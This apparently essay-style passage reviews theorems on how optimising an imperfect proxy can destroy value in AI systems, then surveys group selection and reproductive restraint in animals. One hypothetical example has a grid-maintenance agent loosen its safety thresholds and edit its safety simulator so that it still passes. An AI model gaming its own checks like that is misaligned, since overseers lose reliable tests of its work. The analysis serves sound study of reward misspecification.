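That does not yet mean the final state is bad, but their main theorem identifies when it must be. For any level of utility, however low, and any proxy that omits at least one attribute, optimisation will take utility to that level or below if any one of the omitted attributes can fall far enough. This holds exactly when, for each level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Here, compactness means roughly that nobody can push an attribute up or down for ever while keeping utility at a fixed level.

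The theorem's condition does not hold when value is a simple sum. If V = a + b, the machine can trade one unit of b for one unit of a indefinitely without making people worse off. The theorem therefore applies to values that cannot fully replace one another. Most of what people care about is probably like that, since no amount of entertainment makes up for having no food.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" uses the example of a system that recommends content to users. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers count only revenue and quality. When the system maximises these two in a simulation, total utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

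The paper also discusses two remedies. The proxy can refer to the full state of the world, for instance by penalising changes to anything the designer did not mention. In the example with a and b, a machine that had to leave b at 20 would stop at (80, 20). People can also update the proxy as they see the results. From (80, 20) they could tell the machine to raise b for a while, and it would move towards the best outcome. For this to work, people must notice the shortage of b and be able to change the machine's instructions.

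The model's resource limit carries an important assumption that less of any attribute always makes room for more of another. An optimist about beauty or morality would deny that this holds generally. If b were a by-product of a, say one unit for every four, a machine that maximised a would also produce b, even if nobody mentioned b. The theorem shows what happens when attributes compete for resources, but it cannot show how often usefulness conflicts with beauty.

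### The right attributes in the wrong proportions

A proxy could also include everything people care about but give some of it the wrong weight. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They are responding to an objection, which they credit to Neth, that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered too narrow a range of proxies. They assume that the machine's score rises with every attribute people value, but that it may trade one attribute against another at a different rate than people would.

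A machine that maximises a proxy which rises with every attribute ends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which raising one attribute would mean lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the feasible states are bounded, some proxy of this kind reduces value to a given level or lower if and only if the frontier contains a state with value that low. For example, an automated restaurant's proxy might count both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. One proxy that rises with both is still highest when the kitchen makes as many cheap meals as possible and satisfaction is at its lowest.

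The theorem establishes the worst case, and moderate errors can do much less harm. In the square-root example, suppose the machine triples the weight on a and maximises 3√a + √b. It settles at (90, 10), where V is 12.6 and the best possible is 14.1. With logarithms and the same mistake, it settles at (75, 25), where V is 7.5 and the best possible is 7.8. Leaving b out of the logarithmic version caused an unlimited loss, but giving it a third of its proper relative weight lowers V only slightly. This supports Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples, which remove a value entirely, are a poor guide to the effect of small errors.

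Small errors in a proxy can still lead to bad outcomes in other settings. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that acts over a long period and can reach a valuable goal by way of a useful intermediate state. Suppose that reaching the goal is worth M and that the proxy mistakenly gives a reward of M/20 for each step spent in the intermediate state. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If a full round took 100 steps and nothing else earned a reward, the agent would average only M/100 per step by pursuing the goal. The mistaken reward is small compared with M, but the agent can collect it at every step, so it scores higher on the proxy by staying in the intermediate state for ever and never reaching the goal.

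### How closely the measure must match

Cross and colleagues also ask whether a test before deployment could rule out dangerous proxies. In their model, there are finitely many states of the world, each with a human value between 0 and 1, and the test guarantees that the machine disagrees with people about at most a fraction β of them. If people regard no state as perfect, a proxy that leads to the worst state can pass whenever β is large enough to allow disagreement about a single state, which means at least one divided by the number of states.

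Their example is a railway junction where a machine controls two switches. People value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a collision. A machine that valued the first three exactly as people do but valued the collision at 1 would be right about three-quarters of the settings and still choose the collision. If people regard some states as perfect, a proxy that favours a bad state must also disagree with people about all the perfect ones, so the test can be somewhat looser.

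Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world, no test of this kind is strict enough. Their test allows the proxy to differ slightly from the human value function everywhere, and by more with some small probability. However small the designer makes both allowances, some proxy passes and is still catastrophic. They construct this proxy by adding a very thin spike to the human value function at the worst state, so that this state scores highest on the proxy. A test that samples states at random will almost certainly miss the spike, but a perfect optimiser will find it.

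Cross and colleagues say they prove only that such proxies exist. They call the spike unnatural and expect that, with a strict test, the most natural proxies would serve people well. Their model doesn't include which proxies training tends to produce, so it can't show how likely a catastrophe is. They mention evidence that training tends to produce simple functions. A smooth approximation is probably simpler than the same approximation with a spike at the worst possible place, though this does not rule out errors that are both simple and harmful.

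*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a stronger claim about the likelihood of catastrophe. It considers *consequentialist* objectives, which score only the outcome and not how the agent brought it about. It defines catastrophe by comparison with two agents. The first knows nothing about the world and does little good or harm, like a randomly initialised robot that falls over and lies there. The second is very capable and maximises an arbitrary goal, which is much worse because it rearranges the world to suit that goal. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two agents.

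Their main theorem gives the least information about human preferences that a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ (1 / p) × D.

Here p is the probability, averaged over possible worlds, that a capable agent would succeed in producing the most attainable outcome if it tried. D is a KL divergence between the safety threshold and the level expected from an arbitrary goal, and it grows roughly with the number of bits needed to single out a safe outcome. Dividing by p accounts for the designer not knowing in advance which outcomes will be possible. If each outcome is attainable in only one world in a thousand, the objective must in effect identify a safe choice for about a thousand different situations.

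Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on their scale, an arbitrary goal yields 0.001, and p is one in a million. Then D is about 4 bits, and the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is small by the standards of machine learning. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures for an AI system that maintains an energy grid's software, where specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

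But picking out a safe outcome can take far less information than describing one in full. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough, however long the full description. The enormous figures therefore hold only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or individual outcomes are extremely hard to attain.

The theorem also assumes that the true values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so that learning the value of one gives no information about the others. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to groups of equally valuable outcomes. They argue that the requirement would still be prohibitive because outcomes in a group are likely to be about equally attainable. This seems doubtful for broad groups. "The grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt" covers a vast number of outcomes, and a competent agent could usually reach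 at least one of them. If so, p is close to 1 and the multiplier nearly disappears. The result is most worrying if human preferences are too detailed for any such broad description to capture, which is the fragility thesis.

Their example does show why broad descriptions are hard to turn into a score. The designer rewards the grid agent for fewer outages and for passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its software still passes. A designer who foresaw either trick could easily forbid it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list.

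They also prove a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. They limit the agent by penalising it for moving away from the best that an ignorant agent could do. However little information the designer can supply, some objective and some level of optimisation pressure then produce a better result than that baseline. The only condition is that some of the equally promising ignorant strategies sometimes turn out better than others. An objective too crude for strong optimisation can therefore still be useful when optimisation is weak. The theorem does not give the size of the improvement or a way to find the right pressure.

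### Which assumptions decide the answer

Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that strong optimisation of AI systems is plausibly harmful by default. In their view, designers cannot state exactly what they want, and training never fully achieves even the stated objective. They argue that the resulting mismatch would be harmless only under narrow conditions, and that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful.

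Their claim about the default goes further than the mathematics supports. An error can be unknown without being heavy-tailed, and the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly looked light-tailed. The difficulty of finding the breaking point is more serious, because a small test rarely contains the errors that matter. In the 1/x³ example, a developer who checked 100 candidates would have only about a one-in-ten chance of seeing an error above 10, even though errors of about that size determine which of 1,000 candidates scores highest.

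The developer needs to know whether the score omits an attribute entirely or merely gives it too little weight. Human ratings may cover many qualities that nobody wrote down, since a rater can dislike an answer without explaining why. But they will leave out effects that raters cannot observe, such as what a recommendation does to a community over several years, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would not capture those effects.

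The theorems about catastrophic proxies mostly describe a perfect optimiser, or one whose power grows without limit. If a spike covers a billionth of all states, a system that samples a million states at random and takes the best has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting it. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that deliberately limit the search, such as *quantilisers*, which choose at random from among the top-scoring options instead of taking the best. A quantiliser that draws from the top 1% of options can make any particular option at most 100 times as likely as it was under the original distribution. But where errors are benign, limiting the search sacrifices value. In the normal example, stopping at 1,000 candidates instead of a million would lose about 1.1 units of value.

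The assumption about shared resources also matters outside AI. Natural selection favours reproduction, a criterion that omits almost everything people value, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument implies the loss only of things that an organism could give up to leave more offspring. A bird's colours may not reduce its number of offspring, and may even help it find a mate, but a fox's restraint directly means it leaves fewer.

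## Reproductive restraint in theory and in nature

In *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), Wynne-Edwards argued that many kinds of animals keep their numbers down through social conventions. Birds compete for territories, for example, and those without one do not breed. Starlings gather in huge flocks at dusk, which in his view let them sense how crowded the area was and breed less if there were too many of them. He argued that such habits had spread because groups without them ate up their food supply and disappeared.

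In *For the Good of the Species*, Turchin defends selection between groups as a force in evolution, but he calls this early version naive. Its supporters pointed to what a habit did for the group without working out what it did to the individuals that had it, and Wynne-Edwards's critics started from that omission.

### Fewer eggs, more chicks

The ornithologist David Lack argued that birds lay the number of eggs from which they can raise the most young. Suppose a lone chick has a 90% chance of surviving, and the chance falls by 10 percentage points with each additional egg because the parents have to divide the food. Four eggs then give 2.4 survivors on average, five give 2.5 and eight give 1.6, so a bird that stops at five raises more young than it would by laying more.

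The two theories predict different results if someone adds an egg to the nest. If the bird was limiting its brood for the sake of others, it should raise more chicks, whereas Lack's account predicts that it will raise fewer. A fair test has to count the young that parents raise over their whole lives, because parents that raise an extra chick this year may be too worn out to breed next year.

Skipping a breeding season can also be selfish. A reader of *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* pointed out that selection depends on an animal's share of later generations. In a population that halves every year, one offspring next year makes up as large a share as two offspring this year. An animal may therefore gain by waiting out a famine. Another reader mentioned rabbits, which reabsorb their embryos under stress even though this can leave them infertile. Yudkowsky replied that the biologist George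 Williams had dealt with such cases in the 1960s by showing that apparent restraint closely matched what was best for the individual. Williams also argued that biologists should appeal to selection between groups only when selection between individuals cannot explain a trait.

The biologist John Maynard Smith asked in 1964 whether selection between groups could produce restraint. He imagined mice living in haystacks. One mated female founds each colony, her descendants breed there for several generations, and then all the mice leave and mix before founding new colonies. Timid mice use the food more carefully, so a haystack of timid mice sends out more young. But wherever the two types live together, aggressive mice replace timid ones. Timidity can survive only if enough colonies start without any aggressive genes and stay free of them. Maynard Smith thought this would be rare in nature. His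 model made it rarer by assuming that aggressive mice completely take over every mixed haystack before any mice leave. If the mice left sooner, mixed haystacks would also send out some timid mice.

### When restraint can spread

Later theory replaced the haystack model with a general condition. Suppose each restrained fox gives up a fraction C of its offspring, which leaves more rabbits for the whole group. If every fox in a group is restrained, the extra rabbits raise each fox's reproductive success by B. If only half are, the increase is B/2 for restrained and unrestrained foxes alike.

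Within any group, then, the unrestrained foxes do better, by exactly C. The restrained foxes can come out ahead overall only if they tend to live in groups with more restrained members. The difference between the average share of restrained foxes in a restrained fox's group and in an unrestrained fox's group equals a quantity that geneticists call F_ST, the share of all genetic variation that lies between groups. Restrained foxes therefore receive B × F_ST more benefit than the others and pay C for it. Restraint spreads if

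C / B < F_ST.

For example, suppose half of all foxes are restrained, and restrained foxes make up 60% of some groups and 40% of an equal number of others. A restrained fox then lives in a group that is on average 52% restrained, and an unrestrained fox in one that is 48% restrained. F_ST is 0.04, so the benefit must be more than 25 times the cost. If the groups were 90% and 10% restrained, F_ST would be 0.64 and a benefit 1.6 times the cost would be enough.

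Yudkowsky cites a simulation with groups of 25, in which altruism lowers an individual's reproductive success by 3% and a group of only altruists does twice as well as a selfish one. Newcomers from other groups replace 20% of the animals that die. Altruists survive alongside selfish individuals in this setup, but small changes to these conditions eliminate the altruists or reduce them to a minority.

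| Group size | Cost C | Benefit B | C / B | F_ST in random groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3% | 100% | 0.03 | 0.04 | both types persist |
| 50 | 3% | 100% | 0.03 | 0.02 | selfish type takes over |
| 25 | 6% | 100% | 0.06 | 0.04 | selfish type takes over |
| 25 | 3% | 50% | 0.06 | 0.04 | selfish type takes over or forms a large majority |

The fifth column is a rough guide. If chance alone decides who joins which group, F_ST is one divided by the group size. The rule predicts all four results, but partly by luck, because the simulated groups did not form at random. Locally born animals fill four vacancies in five. This helps the altruists by making the members of a group more alike, but it also hurts them because the extra young in a thriving group mostly compete with one another for places.

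Restraint in breeding is an unpromising candidate for group selection because it directly reduces an animal's number of offspring. A fox that raises four cubs instead of five loses 20% of its offspring. If restraint doubled the success of the group, the rule for random groups would require fewer than five foxes per group. Yudkowsky gives a similar figure from the simulation, where groups must have only around five members once the loss exceeds 10%.

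The cells of an animal's body easily meet this condition. They descend from one fertilised egg, so nearly all the genetic variation among cells lies between bodies and F_ST is close to 1. Selection can therefore favour almost any sacrifice by a cell that helps the body, and most body cells do stop dividing when the body needs them to. Turchin counts multicellular organisms and insect colonies among the great successes of selection between groups. But he largely agrees with the critics that biologists do not often find genetic group selection in the field today.

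### Predators on a grid

The fox calculation treats a population as a set of separate groups. Other models place individuals on a map, where each one breeds into neighbouring sites and uses up the food around it. Werfel and Bar-Yam (2004), in *The evolution of reproductive restraint through social communication*, simulated predators, parasites and pathogens in this way. The predators consistently evolved to respond to a signal of overcrowding by breeding less. Wynne-Edwards had proposed a very similar mechanism for the starlings.

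Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2017), in *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection*, explain why reproductive restraint can succeed in a spatial model. A greedy variant outbreeds its neighbours, perhaps for many generations, but its descendants inherit the surroundings it has depleted, and others from richer areas eventually replace them. The greedy variant therefore has more grandchildren but eventually fewer descendants. Averaging over the whole population hides this because it spreads the damage evenly over everyone.

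Werfel and colleagues simulated a more extreme form of restraint, in which consumers die at a set rate even if they have food. These mortal consumers did better than immortal ones at every setting tested. Most biologists explain ageing without assuming that death itself is beneficial. They argue that few animals live to be old, so selection only weakly removes genes that do harm late in life. In response, Werfel and colleagues cite cases such as the octopus, which usually dies after breeding but can survive and mate again if a surgeon removes a certain gland.

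The result requires food that consumers can exhaust locally and offspring that do not travel far. Under those conditions, a consumer's neighbours are mostly its relatives, so restraint mainly benefits others that carry the same genes. The simulated offspring settle in the next square, which may fairly describe a fungus or a virus spreading through tissue. But young foxes often leave home, and the further they go, the less they benefit from their parents' restraint.

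### Prudent predators in food webs

Ecologists call a predator *prudent* if it catches enough prey to sustain its population without destroying its food supply. The ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin proposed that predators had evolved to be prudent. Maynard Smith and Montgomery Slatkin objected in 1973 that this would require group selection, which they thought unlikely. In *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs*, Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg (2022) call the arguments of the 1970s untenable.

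In a standard model of one predator and one prey, the two coexist without large swings in numbers only if the predator's attack rate (how readily it catches prey) lies within a roughly tenfold range. Below that range, the predator starves. Not far above it, the swings become so wide that the prey dies out, and then so does the predator. Animals hunt and hide in such varied ways that attack rates ought to vary much more than a hundredfold, so most pairs should fail to coexist if chance alone set the rates.

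Earlier models had shown that prudence can evolve when one predator and one prey live scattered over many patches. These models also predict frequent local booms and crashes, but the sources disagree about how common these are. Yudkowsky writes that observation decided the dispute over Wynne-Edwards, because predators did not restrain their breeding and "predator-prey systems crash all the time". Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg describe such cycles as ecological curiosities. They cite field reports and reviews, whereas Yudkowsky cites none and says he has forgotten which species was in dispute. Stable numbers do not prove restraint, however, because prey can also survive by hiding well or recolonising empty patches.

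Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg's own mechanism depends on predators eating several kinds of prey. For example, unusually efficient foxes might reach an island with rabbits, voles and beetles, and be best at catching rabbits. As rabbits become scarce, the voles and beetles keep the foxes numerous, so the foxes go on catching rabbits until none are left. The foxes then live on prey that suits them less well, which weakens them enough that a disease or a new competitor they could once have withstood wipes them out. Less efficient foxes would have kept their rabbits, lasted longer and had more time to colonise other islands.

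In the simulation, a lineage's success is the number of other patches it colonises, which equals the rate at which it sends out successful colonists multiplied by how long it lasts. A higher attack rate makes colonising easier, with diminishing returns, but shortens the time to extinction. Runs that began with attack rates up to a hundred times apart all converged on about the same rate. The result held even when a prudent species included unrestrained members, which outcompete the others while invading a new patch. Selection acts on the individuals that found new populations, and the descendants of greedier founders die out sooner, so restraint evolves without any predator giving up food for the good of its group.

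The result depends on the model's assumption that only about one mutation in five raises the attack rate, since random changes to a finely adjusted trait usually damage it. Without that bias, the attack rate would still settle, but at a level so high that prey species would dwindle and every predator would eventually die out. The prudence in this model is therefore a compromise between selection, which raises the attack rate, and harmful mutations, which keep lowering it.

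### Field tests of prudence

Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg propose three tests. The first concerns how fast a predator population can grow when it is rare, which their mechanism should keep within limits. Fisheries scientists measure something closely related. They divide the number of young fish that mature when a stock is at a fifth of its unfished size by the number that mature when it is at full size. This ratio tends to be near 0.8 across many stocks, and nobody had a good explanation why. A food-web model of fish populations also produced a value near 0.8. The agreement is encouraging, but a single typical value could have several causes.

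The second test compares the density of food a species needs with the density it lives among, which should be similar if the species is prudent. Sea plankton that feed on other plankton pass this test. Water fleas, which live in fresh water where food is usually more plentiful, also clear food from the water about ten times more slowly than their marine counterparts, the copepods. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any population limited by food tends to eat the supply down to roughly the level it needs. A greedier species would also end up close to its minimum, but with less food around it.

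The third test uses invasive species, whose attack rates evolved elsewhere and may be too high for their new home. If the mechanism is real, an invader should multiply, deplete its prey, level off and later decline for some apparently separate reason. North American signal crayfish in Sweden fit this pattern well. Most of the populations in 44 lakes grew fast and stabilised, but 41% of them collapsed after an average of 10.8 years and did not recover. The researchers ruled out predatory eels and crayfish plague as causes and thought the crayfish overexploiting their food was a likely explanation. On reefs in the Bahamas, lionfish increased by about 71% a year, held steady for between two and more than seven years, and in some places then fell by up to 99%. Argentine ants had vanished from 40% of the 150 New Zealand sites where people had recorded them.

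A comb jelly that invaded the Black Sea is a less clear case. Its numbers peaked in 1989, when anchovies declined sharply, and then fell about fivefold over three years. They fell again in 1999, two years after the arrival of a second jelly that feeds almost entirely on the first. The second jelly could have caused that later fall however prudent the comb jelly had been. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg chose these cases as illustrations and say that only a systematic review could show how common the pattern is. The invasions are good evidence that greedy predators can cause their own decline, but only indirect evidence that native predators became prudent because greedier lineages died out.

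### Viruses and their hosts

Biologists can study restraint closely in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, because they can watch phages evolve and identify the mutations involved. Bacteria are a phage's food supply. Domingo-Calap, Mora-Quilis and Sanjuán (2020), in *Social Bacteriophages*, review an experiment in which the phage ID11 evolved in conditions where it could spread only locally. A change to a single amino acid in its shell made it worse at attaching to bacteria. The bacteria therefore had more time to multiply before the phage infected them, and the phage ended up killing larger patches of bacteria than before.

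In another phage, Ø2, local spread was not always enough to preserve restraint. When bacteria were scarce, the greedy variants won whether or not the phages could mix freely. Spatial structure affected the outcome only when bacteria were plentiful. Restraint therefore failed in this experiment when food was already short, whereas Wynne-Edwards expected animals to limit their reproduction so that food would not run out.

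The same logic applies to how severe a disease is. Suppose one strain infects one new person a day and kills its host in three days, so it infects three people. A milder strain infects someone every other day, but its host lives for ten days, so it infects five. A third infects someone every ten days and its host lives for twenty, so it infects two. The second strain spreads best. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg point out that this is the calculation in their food-web model, with hosts in place of patches. The word "prudent" may offer little comfort, since the winning strain still kills its host in ten days.

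### Mongooses that do not hold back

Banded mongooses live in groups where most females breed and usually give birth on the same day. In *Reproductive control via eviction (but not the threat of eviction)*, Cant, Hodge and colleagues (2010) followed 20 groups in Uganda for more than 12 years. The females raised the most pups each when an intermediate number bred, because pups in very large litters competed for food. The group would therefore have benefited from some restraint.

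The researchers instead saw older, dominant females attack younger ones and drive them out of the group. Dominant females did this 31 times, evicting 186 females in total. Evictions were more likely when a group contained many potential mothers, and pregnant females were at greater risk of eviction than others.

One theory holds that younger females should anticipate eviction and breed less. Cant and colleagues found no sign of this restraint. Females were no less likely to give birth when the group had many potential mothers, although eviction was most likely then. Of the 32 females that were evicted while pregnant and later rejoined their groups, 25 had aborted before returning. The returning females were as likely as before to be pregnant in the next round of breeding. They had little reason to restrain their breeding, because they could usually return after aborting and because the dominants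 often evicted non-pregnant females too.

Threats do work in some other species. In certain fish, each subordinate limits its own growth to avoid provoking the next larger fish, which has one obvious rival to watch. *When Resistance Is Useless* (2004) models ants, bees and wasps, where other members of the colony can police selfish individuals so effectively that trying to breed gains them nothing. Yudkowsky accepts that such enforcement changes the argument, and notes that the early group selectionists had not proposed it. The resulting restraint is real, but it comes from coercion, so a person who hoped to find harmony in nature might be as uneasy about the policed ant as about the mongoose.

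### Fossils of costly competition

Selection between species is slower still, and the best evidence comes from fossils. In some ostracods, which are tiny crustaceans with hinged shells, males have longer shells than females to make room for a large sperm pump. In *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods*, Martins, Puckett and colleagues (2018) used this difference to estimate how much males invested in reproduction in 93 species that lived in what is now Mississippi between about 84 and 66 million years ago. The species with the highest male investment had an estimated extinction rate ten times that of the species with the lowest.

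Turchin considers this a clear case of selection at two levels. Within a species, males that invest more father more young, but species in which this goes too far tend to die out, so most species end up somewhere in between. He thinks Wynne-Edwards would have felt vindicated, though he notes that Martins and colleagues do not mention multilevel selection. He also reports a tenfold difference in the probability of extinction, but the paper gives a tenfold difference in the rate. Over a long enough period, a species with either rate would probably die out, so the probabilities would not differ tenfold.

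Selection within ostracod species evidently carried male investment to dangerous levels, and extinction then removed some of those species. The fossils do not show that males ever limited their investment. One of Turchin's readers recalled that Williams and Maynard Smith themselves accepted a similar argument about sex. An individual that reproduces without a mate gains an immediate advantage, but its lineage is more likely to die out later. They thought species-level selection could work in this case because few species switch to asexual reproduction. It would work less well on a trait that changes easily within a species, because individual selection would keep restoring what extinction removed. Turchin agreed that the ostracod result is hard to interpret until someone explains why male investment varied so much between species.

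The measure is also indirect. *Correlation between investment in sexual traits and valve sexual dimorphism* notes that differences between the sexes can come from evolution in females, so they don't necessarily indicate competition between males. A follow-up by Martins, Hunt and colleagues (2020), *Shifts In Sexual Dimorphism Across a Mass Extinction In Ostracods*, looked at the mass extinction 66 million years ago. Species with very high male investment became rarer across the extinction, as Turchin's account would suggest, but so did those with very low investment. The move away from high investment came largely from changes within surviving genera rather than from the loss of whole genera.

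### The case for multilevel selection

The modern successor to group selection is *multilevel selection*, in which selection acts simultaneously between individuals within groups and between groups. *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (2026) argues that biologists wrongly believe this idea lacks evidence. It lists 280 supporting studies published between 1976 and 2024, 100 from the field and 180 from the laboratory. The organisms studied range from viruses to humans, and 199 of the studies were published in 2012 or later.

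A study counts as "support" here if researchers measured selection at more than one level, even if selection between individuals was stronger. The review focuses on field studies that relate an individual's success both to its own traits and to the average traits of its group. In the 21 studies with usable figures, the trait was size or something close to it. Selection at the two levels sometimes acted in the same direction and sometimes in opposite directions. In a study of jewelweed, a wild plant, group selection was stronger than individual selection and opposed it. But individual selection was stronger in at least ten of the 21 studies.

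Critics can accept nearly all of this and still reject Wynne-Edwards's theory. By the review's definition, multilevel selection occurs whenever an individual's reproduction depends on the make-up of its group. A plant that sets fewer seeds because tall neighbours shade it would qualify, even though no plant has given up anything for another. Maynard Smith and Williams did not deny that neighbours affect reproduction, but they doubted that selection between groups often overcomes selection within them. A list of studies that measured both kinds of selection cannot settle how often this happens.

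The way the review chose its studies also limits what the total can show. It left out 166 empirical papers that mentioned group-level selection only as a possible explanation, and so kept those whose conclusions most favoured it. The review acknowledges that journals are likely to have published fewer studies that found no group-level selection. Almost two-thirds of the 280 are laboratory studies, and in some of those the researchers chose which groups would breed. Such experiments show that populations can respond to selection between groups, but not how often that selection occurs in nature.

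Some critics add that group selection is only another way of counting the benefits that animals give their relatives. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg hold that the two are mathematical methods rather than rival processes, and that they give the same results wherever both apply. The review rejects this equivalence. The fox calculation does not depend on who is right, because under either method restraint spreads only if enough of its benefit reaches others with the same genes.

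Advocates of group selection rightly point out that researchers who measure only individuals cannot detect group effects, so older field studies that found none are weak evidence that none exist. But to support Wynne-Edwards's original claim, a field study would have to show that some animals raise fewer young over their lifetimes than they could, and that their groups survive enough longer, or send out enough more colonists, to make up for the loss.

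## Breeding experiments with beetles, hens and plants

A breeder chooses which groups reproduce according to a criterion, and can repeat the experiment with that criterion reversed. If several traits would satisfy the criterion, she also learns which of them evolves. Later accounts have changed some of the best-known results, so this section describes what each researcher did.

### Colonies of flour beetles

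Red flour beetles live and breed in flour and eat one another's eggs and young. Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, kept them in separate colonies and counted the adults in each colony every 37 days. In one treatment, he founded the next round of colonies from those with the most adults and discarded the rest. In another, he used those with the fewest. Each new colony descended from a single old one, so differences between colonies could build up from round to round. In the control, he favoured neither large nor small colonies, to see what selection between individuals did by itself.

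Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) report in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* that, after nine rounds, the colonies selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20. Wade reports that the control colonies shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50, which he attributes to selection between individuals. Selecting the largest colonies therefore mostly preserved the beetles' starting numbers rather than increasing them. Inbreeding may have contributed to the control colonies' decline, but it cannot easily explain why the large line did not shrink as much, since its colonies were isolated too.

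Cannibalism is a likely reason for the decline. A beetle that eats its neighbours' young gains food and removes future rivals, so cannibals can spread through a colony even as its numbers fall. Selection for large colonies had to overcome this advantage, whereas selection for small colonies also favoured cannibals.

A colony can have few adults on day 37 because the females lay few eggs, the eggs are infertile, the young develop too slowly to be counted as adults, or other beetles eat them. Wade found that selection between colonies affected egg-laying, fertility, development time, body weight and cannibalism. Goldsby and colleagues add that cannibalism was more common in the small line than in the large one.

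Yudkowsky writes that the adults in this experiment came to eat the young, "especially female larvae". He is right about the cannibalism, but selection also changed other traits. If the beetles in the small line also laid fewer eggs, part of the response was close to the restraint Wynne-Edwards had expected.

Neither Wade's summary nor the account by Goldsby and colleagues mentions a preference for female larvae, and it is hard to see why selection would have favoured one. A flour beetle generation takes about a month, so a surviving female larva would add one adult to the count on day 37, just as a male would, and her own young would rarely mature in time to be counted. A shortage of females could lower the numbers only in the following round.

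The number of adults was also a crude measure of restraint. Wade selected only for a low count, so a colony of cannibals could score as well as a colony of restrained breeders. His experiment is good evidence that selection for small groups can produce behaviour people find repellent, but weaker evidence about what would evolve if groups survived by making their food last, as Wynne-Edwards proposed.

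### Hens selected by the cage

Hens that share a cage may pull out one another's feathers, and sometimes they kill and eat their cagemates. Egg producers often trim the birds' beaks to limit the damage. William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, tried to breed hens that could live together without injuring one another. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment he began in 1982 with White Leghorns, a common laying breed. He housed the daughters of each cock together in one cage, then kept or rejected the whole family according to how the group performed. He maintained an unselected control line of hens that lived alone.

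| Selected line, in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

The 160% increase that popular accounts report is the rise from 91 to 237 eggs per hen. The average counts every hen that started the year, so each early death lowers it. Longer survival alone would have raised it to about 181 eggs (348 days × 0.52 eggs per day). Most of the increase therefore came from fewer deaths, and the rest from faster laying. Egg weight did not change. By generation 6, the selected hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens living alone, 9.1% of which died in a year.

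Most of the improvement in survival had happened by the third generation, which surprised Muir. These figures compare the line with itself several generations earlier, so better conditions in the later years could have contributed. Comparing different stocks at the same time avoids this problem. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Kinder, Gentler Hens For the '90s*, Muir said that after about 30 weeks in cages of 12 without beak-trimming, 40% of commercial hens had died but only 4% of his. The Western Producer's *Hens that play together, lay together* (2009) reports that 89% of a commercial line and 20% of Muir's died in a later comparison. The death rates vary a lot between the two comparisons, but the group-selected birds survived much better in both.

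Muir told the newspaper that he looked only at how many eggs the hens produced, not at their behaviour. Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper on the hens' behaviour, describe a slightly broader criterion that included survival as well as egg production. Peacefulness was still not an explicit target, but it directly helped meet the criterion because hens that died stopped laying.

In this case, selecting on an economic criterion largely produced an outcome that humans value. Muir treats the fall in mortality as evidence of better well-being, and it probably is, but a hen can survive in a crowded cage without living well. A breed that tolerates crowding also makes it cheaper for farmers to keep birds crowded.

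### The violent hens in popular accounts

Most retellings describe two experiments. Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), an interview with Muir by the biologist David Sloan Wilson, begins with Wilson's version. Muir supposedly kept nine hens to a cage and bred from the most productive hen in each. After several generations, the hens were so aggressive that a photograph shows only three survivors in a cage, and egg output had fallen sharply. In a parallel experiment, he bred from all the hens in the best cages and got the 160% increase.

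ScienceBlog gives a similar account, but Purdue Alumnus, the university's magazine, reports that Muir filled one cage with an average group of good layers and another with the most prolific individuals. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* repeats the point that breeding from the most productive hens can lower total output, and uses it to argue for judging scientists by how their groups perform.

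Muir's papers describe one selected line and one unselected control, but no line bred from the best hen in each cage. Craig and Muir compared the selected line, the unselected control from which it descended, and a commercial strain. The violent birds in the newspaper comparisons were also commercial hens, which The Western Producer describes as bred for individual production.

Muir explains in the interview that companies bred such birds by moving candidates into individual cages and counting their eggs, because nobody can tell which hen in a shared cage laid which egg. The same problem would have made the popular version of his experiment hard to carry out. Muir did not correct Wilson's account and said he had expected the results. But he also said he had used a poultry company's birds to demonstrate them, which fits the design in the papers.

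Picking the best layer in each shared cage would favour hens that gain by attacking the others. A hen caged alone has nobody to attack, so selecting her for egg production neither rewards nor penalises aggression directly. The commercial strain therefore shows what can happen when a breeder's score leaves out how animals treat one another. Whether selection for egg-laying made the strain more violent remains unknown from these comparisons, because none of them included its ancestors under the same conditions.

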